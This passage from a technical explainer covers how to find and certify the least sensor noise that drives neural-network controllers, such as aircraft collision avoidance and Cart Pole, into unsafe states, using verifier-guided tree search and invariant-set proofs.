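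However, the attacks were not especially strong. The published PGD algorithm uses a single start and a fixed step size, and it returns the last point instead of the best one. The study shows that a basic attack can miss the worst case on small control networks, but a well-tuned attack would probably have come closer to the verifier's result.

### From one decision to a whole run

Proofs about individual decisions can sometimes cover a whole run. Suppose a discrete controller operates in a deterministic simulator, and a verifier proves that no perturbation within ε changes the action at any hour of the undisturbed run. The first action then stays the same, so the true state at the second hour is the same too, and so on to the end.

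The argument fails as soon as one action changes, because the system then enters states that the undisturbed run never visited, and the distances measured along that run don't apply there. Distances found by an attack can't support the argument at all, because the attack may have missed a smaller change. The bound may also be far too cautious, because many changed actions do little harm, as on Broda-Milian's controller.

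Some controllers fail even without an attacker. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard studied controllers that swing a pendulum or a pole upright. They found that controllers with high average rewards could still fail persistently from particular starting states, and used interval arithmetic to prove that these failures were not caused by rounding errors. Deep networks had fewer such failures than the short formulas that imitated them. A tester should therefore simulate many starting states as well as many perturbations.

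### The least noise that leads to an unsafe state

For a whole run, the minimum-norm question is how much the readings must be perturbed to bring the system to an unsafe state, such as a collision. One measure of the noise in a run is its largest single perturbation under l∞, expressed as a percentage of each reading's range. For a discrete controller, a search that combines a verifier with a tree of possible runs can find the smallest noise level that leads to an unsafe state.

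The tree starts from the initial state and has one branch for each action. At each state, the verifier finds the smallest perturbation that would make the controller take each action, which is zero for the action it would take anyway. The search always continues from the state reachable with the least noise and stops when that state is unsafe.

Suppose an aircraft makes two decisions, each to go straight or turn left:

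| First action (noise needed) | Second action (noise needed) | Largest noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight (0) | straight (0) | 0 | safe |
| straight (0) | left (1.2%) | 1.2% | collision |
| left (0.8%) | straight (0) | 0.8% | safe |
| left (0.8%) | left (0.5%) | 0.8% | collision |

The search first follows the branches that need no noise and finds them safe. It then takes the left turn that needs 0.8% noise, because the other collision needs 1.2%. A second left turn leads to a collision. No attack below 0.8% can cause a collision within these two steps. If the tester stops early, the noise level the search has reached is still a proven lower bound on the noise needed for a collision.

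Experiments with this method cover four systems:

- **Aircraft collision avoidance.** Noise of 0.63% of the input range was enough to cause a near-collision. The search ran backwards from collision states until it reached a safe one.
- **Aircraft formation flying.** The smallest noise that led to a collision was 7.1%, or less than 100 feet of error in position.
- **Cart Pole.** Least-noise attacks tended to push the cart to the right, which suggests that the controller is weaker on that side.
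- **Lunar Lander.** The controller crashed from many starting states without any noise, and from others only when the readings were false.

Every least-noise run needed false readings at more than one step. In the two aircraft systems, most runs needed them at more than 75% of the steps. A single false reading might still cause a failure, but its error would have to be larger.

The Cart Pole experiments also compared the method with three attacks, over 50 trials in which the least noise was 1.6%:

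| Attack | Noise at first success | Noise at which every trial succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, only when the controller strongly prefers one action | 14.7% | 23.9% |
| Planning model that picks the most critical steps | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues | 1.65% | 2.5% |

A tester who ran only the PGD attack would have overestimated the safe level of noise by a factor of nine. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two attacks, which aim to disturb few steps rather than keep the noise low. But they typically disturbed about eight steps, while some of the least-noise runs needed only six. The learned adversary came very close to the proven minimum, but it needed more noise to succeed every time.

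The main drawback is the size of the tree. The Cart Pole tests were limited to 15 steps, which gives 32,768 possible runs with two actions. A battery controller with 20 actions has 8,000 possible runs over three hours and about 10³¹ over a day. The search doesn't visit every run, but each new branch takes several calls to the verifier. The guarantee also covers only one starting state and, when the search runs forwards, a limited number of steps.

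An outer search looked for the worst starting state in the collision-avoidance system, using earlier results to choose which states to try next. It came close to the minimum after about 110 tree searches, while random choice needed more than 200. However, it usually settled on 0.65% rather than the true minimum of 0.63%.

### Certifying the loop with an invariant set

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) avoid the tree and prove a bound that holds for any length of time. They look for an invariant set, a range of states and readings that the system can't leave once inside.

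Take a system whose next state is half its current state plus the controller's action. It starts at zero, and its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. The proof has three steps:

1. A verifier shows that the action stays between −0.2 and 0.2 for every reading between −0.6 and 0.6.
2. With actions of that size, the state can never exceed 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + …, which adds up to 0.4.
3. The reading can therefore never exceed 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is within the range that the verifier checked.

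The system can't leave this range, however long the attack lasts. If the sensor error were 0.3, the reading could reach 0.7 and the proof would fail, although the system might still be safe. Wang and colleagues' algorithm then widens the range and repeats the check. It stops without a proof if a state, reading or action would exceed its limit.

The method needs a linear model of the system, with a bound on the model's error. If the system is unstable on its own, like a pole on a cart, the method first separates out a linear part of the controller that stabilises it. The proof doesn't require the network's output to vary smoothly, so it also works for controllers with discrete actions.

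Wang and colleagues tested the new method on a cart-pole controller that received a false reading of the pole's angle. An older method, which bounds the network only by how steeply its output can change, could certify errors up to 0.014 degrees. With the pole allowed to deviate by 0.7 degrees, the new method certified errors 5.3 times as large, about 0.074 degrees.

An attack built from the linear model chooses the sign of the error at each step so that the effects add up. With errors of 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random noise moved the pole by at most 0.073 degrees, while the attack moved it by 0.44. The certificate guarantees a deviation of at most 0.7 degrees at this level of error, so the true worst case lies between 0.44 and 0.7. For errors below 0.014 degrees, the attack and the certificate give nearly the same answer.

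The experiment used a small network, with 16 units in each hidden layer, and disturbed only one reading. The comparison between attack and certificate also used a linearised cart-pole, so it doesn't directly apply to large swings of a real pole. Within those limits, the certificate covers an attack that never ends. The tree search covers only a fixed number of steps, but it can use a nonlinear simulator.
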